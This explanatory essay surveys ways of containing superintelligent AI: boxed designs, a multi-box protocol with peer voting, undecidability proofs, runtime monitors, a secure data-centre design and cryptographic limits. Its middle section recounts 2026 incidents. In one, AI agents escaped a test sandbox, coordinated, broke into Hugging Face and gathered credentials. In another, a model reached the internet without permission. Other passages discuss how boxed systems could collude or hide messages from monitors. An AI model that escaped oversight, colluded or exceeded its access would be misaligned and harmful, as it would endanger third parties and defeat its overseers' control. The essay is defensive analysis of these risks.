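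A more serious gap is that the theorem does not establish when BoMAI becomes unambitious, and it could do a great deal of damage before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early that its reward stops when the door opens, well before it understood the outside world, which it never sees directly. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, still has only informal arguments about this period. A smaller *β* makes eventual safety more likely, but it also lowers the starting weight of the true model, so BoMAI may need the mentor for longer.

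Even an unambitious system may give bad answers. BoMAI gets its reward by convincing the operator, so the reward favours correct answers only where the operator can tell them from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. That works for a mathematical proof or a drug that goes through trials, but less well for something that people deploy everywhere before its faults appear, such as a change to the world's crops.

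BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. This is a good answer if the operator knows which actions are harmless, but BoMAI may have disguised a harmful step as ordinary advice.

The largest gap between the proof and an actual AI system concerns the system's goal. BoMAI maximises the reward of the current episode because its designers defined it that way. Today's leading systems are trained, and their developers can't simply inspect them to see what goal the training has produced. If a trained system cared about anything beyond the current episode, the closed door would no longer remove its reason to influence the operator, who would be as open to persuasion as any other gatekeeper.

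### Several boxes that check one another

Relying on a human operator also limits how well the answers can be judged. In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes replacing human judges with other superintelligences. Several very different systems are kept in separate boxes and can't talk to people or to one another. They share only a monitored noticeboard, where each can post an argument that it is aligned, meaning that its goals are what people intend. Monitors attach a description of the system's current hardware and software, and the system can't edit this description. The other systems check the argument and vote on each system's requests to modify itself. No system can see how the others voted.

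Negozio uses the term "consistent group" for the largest set of systems that regularly agree, and treats the group's majority verdict as the truth. A system gains reputation by agreeing with that verdict and loses it by disagreeing. It may leave its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its argument.

The idea resembles a story about students who blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students agree every time, while two liars who guess at random agree one time in four, and on ten such questions about once in a million attempts. Negozio expects isolated superintelligences to agree consistently only when they are telling the truth, because there are endless ways to lie and they can't choose one together.

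The students' guesses may not be random, though. If each liar names the same front tyre 60% of the time, because it comes to mind first, they agree on about 41% of questions, and on ten in a row about once in 7,000 attempts. The boxed systems share much more than a habit of thought, since Negozio assumes that they all want to be released. Without any message from the others, each could decide to accept every argument whose flaws are hard to demonstrate. They would then agree for a reason unrelated to truth, and could form the consistent group.

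Hidden messages between systems are another weak point. A system that reports a real one gains a great deal of reputation, and the sender is shut down permanently. Negozio dismisses undetected messages on the grounds that "undetected means unreceived", which overlooks a recipient that reads a message and chooses not to report it. The reward for reporting makes that choice less attractive, but may not outweigh what the two systems could gain by working together.

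Negozio's further safeguard is to run several such groups separately and release nobody until each has a candidate. The candidates then inspect the full records of one another's groups. A single aligned candidate can expose a false argument, but the safeguard doesn't help if none of them is aligned.

The protocol doesn't specify how to build a secure box or how to make superintelligences that differ enough from one another, and Negozio says both problems have to be solved first. The protocol would also need a great deal of computing power, and it might run forever without releasing anything if no system can fully align itself. Negozio also lists the combined risk of escape from many boxes as a limitation.

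People get nothing from any of these systems until the first release, because a useful answer would let the system influence them, and after that release they have a superintelligence with no box. Chalmers reports that Yampolskiy would never release a confined AI system, even with reason to think it benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because someone will probably build an unconfined system anyway, and it would be better if the first one were benign. But a mistaken release would create a dangerous unconfined system sooner, and under this protocol the only evidence that a release was safe would be the superintelligences' own claims.

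## The proof that containment is incomputable

A laboratory that does not want to rely on a boxed system's own claims might inspect the system's program to try to work out in advance whether running it would harm anyone. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no procedure can do this for every program. They published a revised version under the same title in 2021. Their argument builds on a 1930s result about the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

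### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it starts with. A program that adds up a list of prices stops, or halts, at the end of the list. A program that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never halts. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can determine, in a finite time, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt on that input.

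Running the program is not enough to determine whether it halts. If it halts, we find out, but if it is still running after a year, it might halt the next day or never.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves the halting problem. Suppose that someone had a perfect one, called Halt. A program is text, so it can take another program's text, or its own, as input. We could then write a program called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses Halt to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If it would, Contrary runs forever, and if it wouldn't, Contrary halts.

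Contrary can be given its own text as input. If Halt then predicts that Contrary will halt, Contrary runs forever. If Halt predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary halts. Halt is wrong either way, so a perfect Halt can't exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the result. The harming problem is to decide, for any *R* and *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. The containment problem is to stop the machine from acting if it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A box that blocked everything would not solve this problem, because it would block harmless actions too.

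Suppose a procedure called Harm solved the harming problem. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could build a program called HaltHarm that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then harms people if *T* halts. HaltHarm does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so we could apply Harm to it to find out whether *T* halts on *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm can't exist, and neither can a solution to the containment problem that depends on it.

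To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and take at least one harmful action. In 2016 they concluded that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 version changes "containment" to "total containment" and explains that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem.

Even a short program can be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, there is no such number. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually open the safe. If it is true, the safe will stay shut forever, but no amount of watching the program can establish this.

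### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, published the main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that engineers need to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can see that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and stops will do nothing else.

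Asking about one particular program does not fully avoid the problem, though. HaltHarm is a single program, and no procedure can judge it on every input because the input can contain any computation. The same could be true of an AI system that runs whatever code it receives. CSER answers that engineers could design the system not to run all the code it is given. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing what to compute.

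Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change. Those tasks require flexibility, but a system could still simulate an epidemic if every simulation had a time limit. CSER also warns that a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

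Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to a different step, the 2021 paper's appeal to Rice's theorem. This theorem extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Fox notes that it covers only properties that depend on inputs and outputs. Two programs may give the same harmless answer while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. If containment requires preventing such leaks, Rice's theorem does not apply, and Fox concludes that whether a procedure could identify contained machines remains an open question. The objection does not defeat the HaltHarm argument if the harm is a definite action, such as opening a valve, and everything before it is harmless, because that argument does not use Rice's theorem.

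### A machine small enough to check

A procedure can always give the right answer for some restricted classes of programs. Suppose a program controls a door and has three bits of memory, so it has eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7. At each step it multiplies its state number by 3, adds 1, and divides by 8, and the remainder is its next state. The door opens only in state 6.

| Starting state | States that follow | Does the door open? |
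|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 5, 0, ... | Never |
| 2 | 7, 6, ... | After two steps |

The program starts at 0 and returns to 0 after four steps. Each state determines the next, so the program will repeat these four states forever. In general, a program with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so a checker that follows it for 2ᵐ steps covers every state it will reach. The checker can also handle HaltHarm here, because a computation that fits into three bits either halts within eight steps or never halts. If a sensor supplies one bit at each step, each state has at most two successors, so the checker has at most 16 transitions to examine.

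Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle this method works for them. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer method might be much faster on most programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right must take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems only from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. Checking every possible input means checking about a million cases if the input has 20 bits, but far too many if it is a page of text.

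The guarantee of halting can also disappear when a program calls the network repeatedly in a loop, as AI agents do. In the preprint of the same paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggest restoring it by limiting the total number of steps. They stress that this makes it decidable whether the program behaves well but does not ensure that it does; a program that always halts may still do harm before it stops.

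### Checkers that sometimes refuse

A checker can be useful without giving the right answer about every program. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the 2021 paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that people could not tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which "makes the containment algorithm unusable". But operators can keep a program switched off while the checker works, and reject it if the checker has not proved it safe within an hour. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system is a checker of this kind. It admits extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe.

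Alfonseca and colleagues say that even in the best case, some small rate of error will remain. That is right if rejecting a harmless program counts as an error, but a checker can limit its errors to such rejections. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that opens the safe if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A checker that never approves a harmful program must withhold approval. The program then does nothing, so the safe stays shut and the checker's only error is rejecting a harmless program.

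Pérez-Acle also tested cautious checks on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The checks reached a verdict on the safety of 98.2% of them and were never wrong. The programs were tiny and nobody had designed them to defeat a checker, so the result is little evidence that such checks would work on a superintelligence.

Cautious checks can also reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. In another test, a crude rule rejected every machine that contained the forbidden action, even if it would never perform that action. The rule accepted 71.9% of safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A cautious checker for a large AI system might reject almost everything people wanted to run.

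In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can sometimes verify one fixed, finite system, but proves that no procedure can decide for every self-modifying system whether its next version will still be safe. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would be just as hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety.

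A laboratory could instead treat every modification as a new program and reject it unless the checker can prove it safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such safeguards as sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness. The practical disagreement is therefore about how capable a system could become if it adopted only changes that a checker could prove safe, a question the theorems do not settle.

### Barriers that do not predict

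The control strategy in the theorem has to predict what a program will do before letting it run. A concrete wall blocks whatever hits it without predicting anything. It fails the theorem's definition of containment only because it also blocks harmless things, and people may be willing to accept that loss.

A monitor is more selective than a wall. It lets a program run and intercepts a forbidden action when the program attempts it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares this method with analysing a program before it runs and with rewriting it. Suppose the harmful step in HaltHarm is to open a valve that releases poison gas. A monitor on the valve doesn't have to work out whether *T* halts. It can wait for as long as *T* runs, even forever, and cut the power if the program then tries to open the valve.

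A monitor must still recognise the harmful action. This is easy with a valve but much harder with text, since a message that looks like ordinary advice may be one step in a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that checks each output with a judging program and replaces any rejected output with an acceptable one. They say that the main difficulty is defining the judging program. A wall may have a gap that its designers overlooked. Both problems are serious, but neither follows from the halting problem.

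### Yampolskiy's wider case against control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". People can verify and fully control some programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, but Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence.

One argument is that the first very capable system may be close to arbitrary in practice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had replied to pessimists that people will design the system, so they won't face an unknown machine from outer space. Yampolskiy answers that a major AI conference drew some 10,000 people, while its safety workshop drew about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91% chance that it would come from people who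 hadn't designed it with safety in mind from the start.

Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system. A system designed with little thought for safety is also not arbitrary in the theorem's sense, because its developers still choose how to build and train it. But it may well be too opaque for anyone to prove much about it, in which case Russell's reply is not very reassuring.

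Yampolskiy also argues that every kind of control sacrifices either safety or control itself. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives the passenger to a gym, because exercise would do them good. Each successive kind of control gives more weight to the car's judgement and less to the passenger's orders.

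The example shows a real conflict, but people manage similar conflicts with taxi drivers. A passenger can let the driver choose where to pull over and still decide the destination. With a superintelligence, the question is whether people could still make the final decision after handing over most of the smaller ones.

To show that explicit control can't be complete, Yampolskiy imagines giving the system the order "Disobey!" The system violates this order whether it obeys or disobeys. This proves that no system can follow every possible order if contradictory ones are included, but not that a system would fail to shut down when told to.

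Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But a barrier requires much less than full prediction. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move, but can be sure it won't move a rook diagonally if the software running the game rejects illegal moves and has no flaw that the program could exploit.

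Yampolskiy thinks AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe, and considers this inadequate when a failure could end humanity. Even if a checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance that it makes at least one grows with the number of programs it checks, just as a box's small daily risk of failure adds up over the years. A system that searches for the checker's mistakes may find one in a few attempts.

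## OpenAI's isolation failures of 2026

AI systems well short of superintelligence have already got past the barriers around them. In July and September 2026, models that OpenAI was developing reached the internet from sandboxes that should have kept them offline. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that restricts which programs an agent can run and whether its actions affect anything outside. Both incidents involved agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software.

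### July: a test of hacking ability

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards that restrain its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

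Safety therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, but agents escaped it, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

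Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), it went to the local police before it knew where the attack came from, and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and investigators made the connection the next day. The agents obtained some private data, but the immediate damage was limited. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

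OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the faults it knew about and let the tests resume, but the people in charge did not realise that agents had been working together. By July 8 the agents were online again. About eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised connection and the discovery of the attack.

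OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the agents left

The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some began to search for solutions on other companies' computers.

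Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from material they found online. They carried on because they believed that their test, like the published version, also checked whether an agent found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. An engineer who looked only at OpenAI's scoring rule would have concluded that an agent with the right answer had no reason to attack anyone. Cohen and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of false belief about reward in their design for a boxed system.

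Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since the agents acquired resources in pursuit of a goal as narrow as a test score. But other agents found the same messages, judged the activity wrong and took no part.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Such a reduction makes any barrier more effective. If 5,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. If each agent becomes a hundred times less likely to get out because it seldom tries, that chance falls to 0.5%. However, one success may be enough to release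 many agents, because in July they told one another what they had found.

### August: a pause and a stronger barrier

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had isolated its sandboxes more strictly and designed new network controls so that no single breach would be enough to reach the internet. It had also begun using its models to automate attacks on its own defences and look for weaknesses.

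OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models could use tools. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the training and testing it covered. The company wrote that the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI also required staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

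### September: a warning that did not stop the run

The new barrier failed on September 20, 33 days after OpenAI announced it. A research model in training was working on a task that involved searching for information. It had no permission to use the internet, but it gained limited access and sent questions to a public chatbot.

This time the monitoring worked. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert.

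If this alert was one of those covered by the 30-minute rule, the run went on for about two hours past the deadline. The warning reached the monitors almost at once, so the delay can't be blamed on the model outwitting them. A mechanism that should have ended the run failed, and the people who could have ended it themselves took hours to do so.

OpenAI then stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. It admitted that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Kahn sees the escape as a sign that the measures OpenAI took after July were insufficient.

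### A halt within 35 seconds

The second pause lasted until October 1. Together the pauses took up about 25 days, or a third of the time since OpenAI discovered the July attack, although the first covered less of the company's work.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. The company announced the change in October, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) presents it as a response to a series of incidents.

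Training offline does not necessarily mean training behind an air gap. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job that runs a model and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The computers running those jobs therefore still exchange signals with other parts of the company's network. The system also stops the models' output if it breaks down itself, which is a sensible response to the September incident, when the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running.

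The 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to intervene. In September, about two hours and 42 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and the end of the run. If the alert had triggered such a halt automatically, the agent would have been online for less than 13 minutes. If the halt had waited for the member of staff, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes. Almost all of that time would have gone on detecting the escape. In July, nobody at OpenAI connected the warning signs for weeks, so a faster halt would have made little difference.

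Halting an agent cannot reverse what it has already done. In thirteen minutes, an agent can send out a password or start a program on someone else's computer, and responding to a system that has spread this way requires cooperation from many other people.

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports weaknesses these tests found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated from one another. It is much better for OpenAI to find such weaknesses itself than to learn of them from another firm's police report. But the tests also show that a strengthened barrier can still have several undiscovered faults, and they can't show how many remain. They are most reassuring when the attacking model is at least as capable as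 the one the barrier has to hold, and a laboratory that has just trained its strongest model has no stronger one to test with.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Aircraft designers can rely on decades of records from similar aircraft, but a new model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could.

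### A data centre designed to keep spies out

In August 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for a much stricter barrier. It describes buildings for running trained AI models, meant to stop the most advanced state attackers from stealing a model, tampering with it or reading the data it handles. RAND sets the standard at Security Level 5, the top of a scale from its earlier work. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the first level stops only amateurs, while the fifth is for an organisation that is a state's priority target.

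The design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts and links some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A diode can consist of an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software change can make it carry data backwards. RAND also recommends leaving out every feature the centre does not need and using mathematical proof to check the most important components. The first recommendation helps with the second, because a small component with a fixed purpose is far easier to verify than a general one.

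RAND intended this design to keep out human attackers. Much of it would also hinder an AI system trying to get out, but some measures work better in one direction than the other.

| Measure | Against people outside | Against the AI system inside |
|---|---|---|
| Strict partitions | An intruder in one part can't easily reach the next | A system that escapes from one part still faces the next |
| One-way links | Nobody can extract data through a link that only carries data in | The system can't send anything through that link either |
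| Proven components | Attackers have fewer faults to exploit | The same holds if the proof covers attacks from inside |
| Fixed software | Nobody can slip in a harmful update | The system can't install new tools |
| Restricted entry | Thieves and saboteurs stay out | The system is already in, but has fewer people to persuade |

The outgoing link is the hardest part to adapt. A data centre that answers questions has to send the answers out, so at least one link must carry data away from the model. A slow link hinders copying much more than it hinders messages, as with Lampson's covert channels. At a million bits a second, a thief would need about three months to extract a one-terabyte model, but a 100-kilobyte program hidden in an answer would get out in less than a second.

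People outside also trust output from the model that they would not trust from an intruder. RAND's measures can prevent an intruder from corrupting a model, but if training has already given the model a harmful goal, the same measures will preserve that goal.

RAND's design would also be hard to use during training or testing, when both of OpenAI's failures occurred, because developers keep changing the model and agents need to run many different programs. RAND's centres have fixed software and limited connections, and few people are allowed inside. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says they could be built today with proven technology. A laboratory could use the partitions and one-way links in its test environments without copying the whole design, but its researchers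 would work more slowly.

### Repairable faults or a failing method

Many security specialists see the July incident as an engineering failure. Paganini (2026), in *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, dismisses talk of an AI "takeover" and blames weak isolation and agents with too much access. In The Stack, a technology news site, an expert named Keirstead asks why the environment had any way out, since high-security tests normally put a hardware data diode in front of the sandbox. Keirstead also says agents should have had to request any software they needed, which a person or another agent would then put somewhere the requesting agents could read but not alter.

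OpenAI's findings support this view. The company had a monitor that would have caught the July agents earlier and instructions that might have made them far less likely to attack, but it used neither in the test. In September, an automatic stop failed and staff were slow to replace it. Engineers know how to fix faults of this kind. Neither incident provides much evidence about a real air gap, because both sandboxes had some connection to services that could reach the internet.

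There is also evidence that the problem goes beyond careless engineering. OpenAI had tested and approved the July sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who tested a version of GPT-5.6 specialised in computer security and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such a model. A virtual machine has too many parts an attacker can probe, and even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds more. Specialists interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) likewise think that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models best at hacking, and that air-gapped testing may be essential.

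The September failure is the more worrying of the two, although it did less harm. By then OpenAI knew the danger and had delayed valuable work to spend weeks strengthening the barrier, yet one of its models found a gap within about a month. This shows at most that software restrictions built in a hurry by a capable company do not reliably hold present models. Stricter barriers might hold them, but nobody should treat an ordinary sandbox as a small version of a box for a superintelligence. A much more capable system would find the faults that these models found and probably others.

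Better engineering could still succeed if it removes faults faster than new models learn to find them. Finding out will take a long time, because a box's daily risk of failure is hard to measure. Two months without an escape would show with 95% confidence only that the daily risk was below about 5%, and by then the company might be training a more capable model.

The incidents also tested only part of what a containment barrier has to do, because the agents in both were seeking answers to assigned tasks, not lasting independence. In July, their efforts to get those answers were so heavy that they brought down one of OpenAI's own services. A system trying to stay free would have had good reason to keep its activity below the level that triggers an alert and to prepare for attempts to shut it down.

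## RAND's safeguards built on physical and mathematical limits

After an AI system escapes containment, people can still try to keep it away from things it could use to do great harm, such as power grids or weapons controls. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater think this could work even against a superintelligence, though not perfectly. They hypothesise that some safeguards rest on limits of computation, information and physics that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that these safeguards could block an attack, or at least slow it down and expose it.

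Such barriers would have a large advantage over a box, which protects people only from the system inside it. A careless or malicious person can download a capable open model and run it without a box. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a world that could stop AI systems as they try to do harm would be safe from all of them, whoever built or controlled them.

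### Four parts of a defence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering. A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics. A protocol sets out how the primitives work together. Practices are the everyday rules that keep a protocol usable, and a threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

Suppose a dam opens its gates only on an order from head office. The primitive might be a digital signature, a code that is very hard to forge without a secret key. The protocol gives each order a new number, so the dam can reject an old order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The practices cover who holds the key and what staff do if they lose it. The threat model might assume an attacker that can read and send any message but can't enter the building, so the signature wouldn't protect against an intruder who opens the gates by hand.

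Stating the threat model lets defenders ask which abilities a superintelligence would need to get past the safeguards, instead of the vaguer question of whether it could. They can then look for tasks that no system could do, however capable. Some calculations need more steps than any computer could perform, and a message can't reveal information it doesn't contain. Changing the physical world takes time, energy and materials.

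The essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that prediction has limits too, because uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make the motion of large objects unpredictable surprisingly quickly. For example, if the error in predicting the positions of tumbling balls doubles every second, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to a metre in about 33 seconds. Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten seconds.

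All these limits lie far above human ability. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep and can copy themselves. It adds that being much better than humans in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage. These claims are compatible with the RAND hypothesis, which requires only that the limits prevent even a superintelligence from defeating some useful defences. The best candidates for such defences come from cryptography.

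### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI system called AIvan tries to intercept it. Each time Vermeer and Heitzenrater give AIvan more powerful abilities, Alice and Bob add a defence.

At first AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, so Alice and Bob move them offline. They then add a Faraday cage to block stray radio signals. They also adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, because such computers could solve some of the problems that protect today's messages. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob rely on a one-time pad, a random key that they use once and then destroy.

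To get through each layer, AIvan must use more time, energy or computing power, which gives the defenders more opportunities to notice the attack. Each layer is also less convenient to use than the last. Two strangers can use a post-quantum algorithm over the internet, but to use a one-time pad they must first share a key in secret.

### Why nobody can break a one-time pad

The key of a one-time pad must be at least as long as the message. Suppose Alice wants to send STAY. She numbers the letters from 0 (A) to 25 (Z), adds a random key letter to each letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25.

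| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Key | H (7) | W (22) | N (13) | E (4) |
| Text sent | Z (25) | P (15) | N (13) | C (2) |

Bob subtracts the same key from ZPNC and reads STAY. AIvan intercepts ZPNC and can try all 456,976 possible keys, but this produces every possible four-letter message exactly once. The key HWNE gives STAY, while UEJY gives FLEE. Alice chose the key at random, so both keys are equally likely, and the intercepted text is no evidence for either message. If AIvan already thought there was a 70% chance that Alice would write STAY, it should still think so after intercepting the text.

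Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 that a one-time pad gives messages of any length information-theoretic security. No amount of computation can break the encryption, because the intercepted text carries no information about the content. AIvan can learn only the length of Alice's message and when she sent it.

The proof assumes that Alice never reuses a key. If she encrypts HOLD with the same four-letter key, she sends OKYH. AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. If it then learns that the first message was STAY, it can work out the second.

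The key must also be truly random. If a program generates a long pad from a 256-bit starting number, there are only as many possible pads as starting numbers, and a system with unlimited computing power could test them all. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the one-time pad failed during the Second World War despite being proven secure. The proof doesn't cover how people make, carry and destroy the keys.

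New physics could defeat the pad in the same indirect way. ZPNC alone would still not reveal the message, but AIvan might be able to read Bob's copy of the key through the wall of a safe. No improvement in computers would break the pad, but it is secure only while the key stays hidden from AIvan's sensors.

Secrecy also doesn't stop AIvan from changing a message. If it correctly guesses that Alice wrote STAY, it can work out the difference between STAY and FLEE, add it to the intercepted text and send Bob the result, MHRI. Bob then subtracts the key and reads FLEE. Alice and Bob can prevent this by using more of their shared key for a check code that AIvan can't calculate. A 40-bit code can reduce the chance that a forgery succeeds to about one in a trillion, however powerful AIvan's computers are.

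A one-terabyte drive could hold enough random key to encrypt a trillion characters of text, so storage is not a great obstacle. Delivering the key is much harder. If each pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own one-time pad, the group needs 499,500 pads. Giving each pair its own pad may be practical for a few military bases or power stations, but not for billions of people who shop and bank online.

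### Trying every key

Most encrypted traffic therefore relies on short keys that protect long messages. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer could in principle try them all and recognise the right one because it turns the intercepted text into something meaningful.

Physics sets a minimum on the energy an ordinary computer needs to do this, because such a computer works irreversibly, erasing old information as it goes. By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, this is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Running the computer colder would not help, because the refrigeration would use at least as much energy as it saved.

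If each trial erases only one bit, trying every key takes about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the search would require its entire output for about 2.5 × 10²⁰ years, or 18 billion times the present age of the universe. On average the search would succeed halfway through, after about 1.3 × 10²⁰ years.

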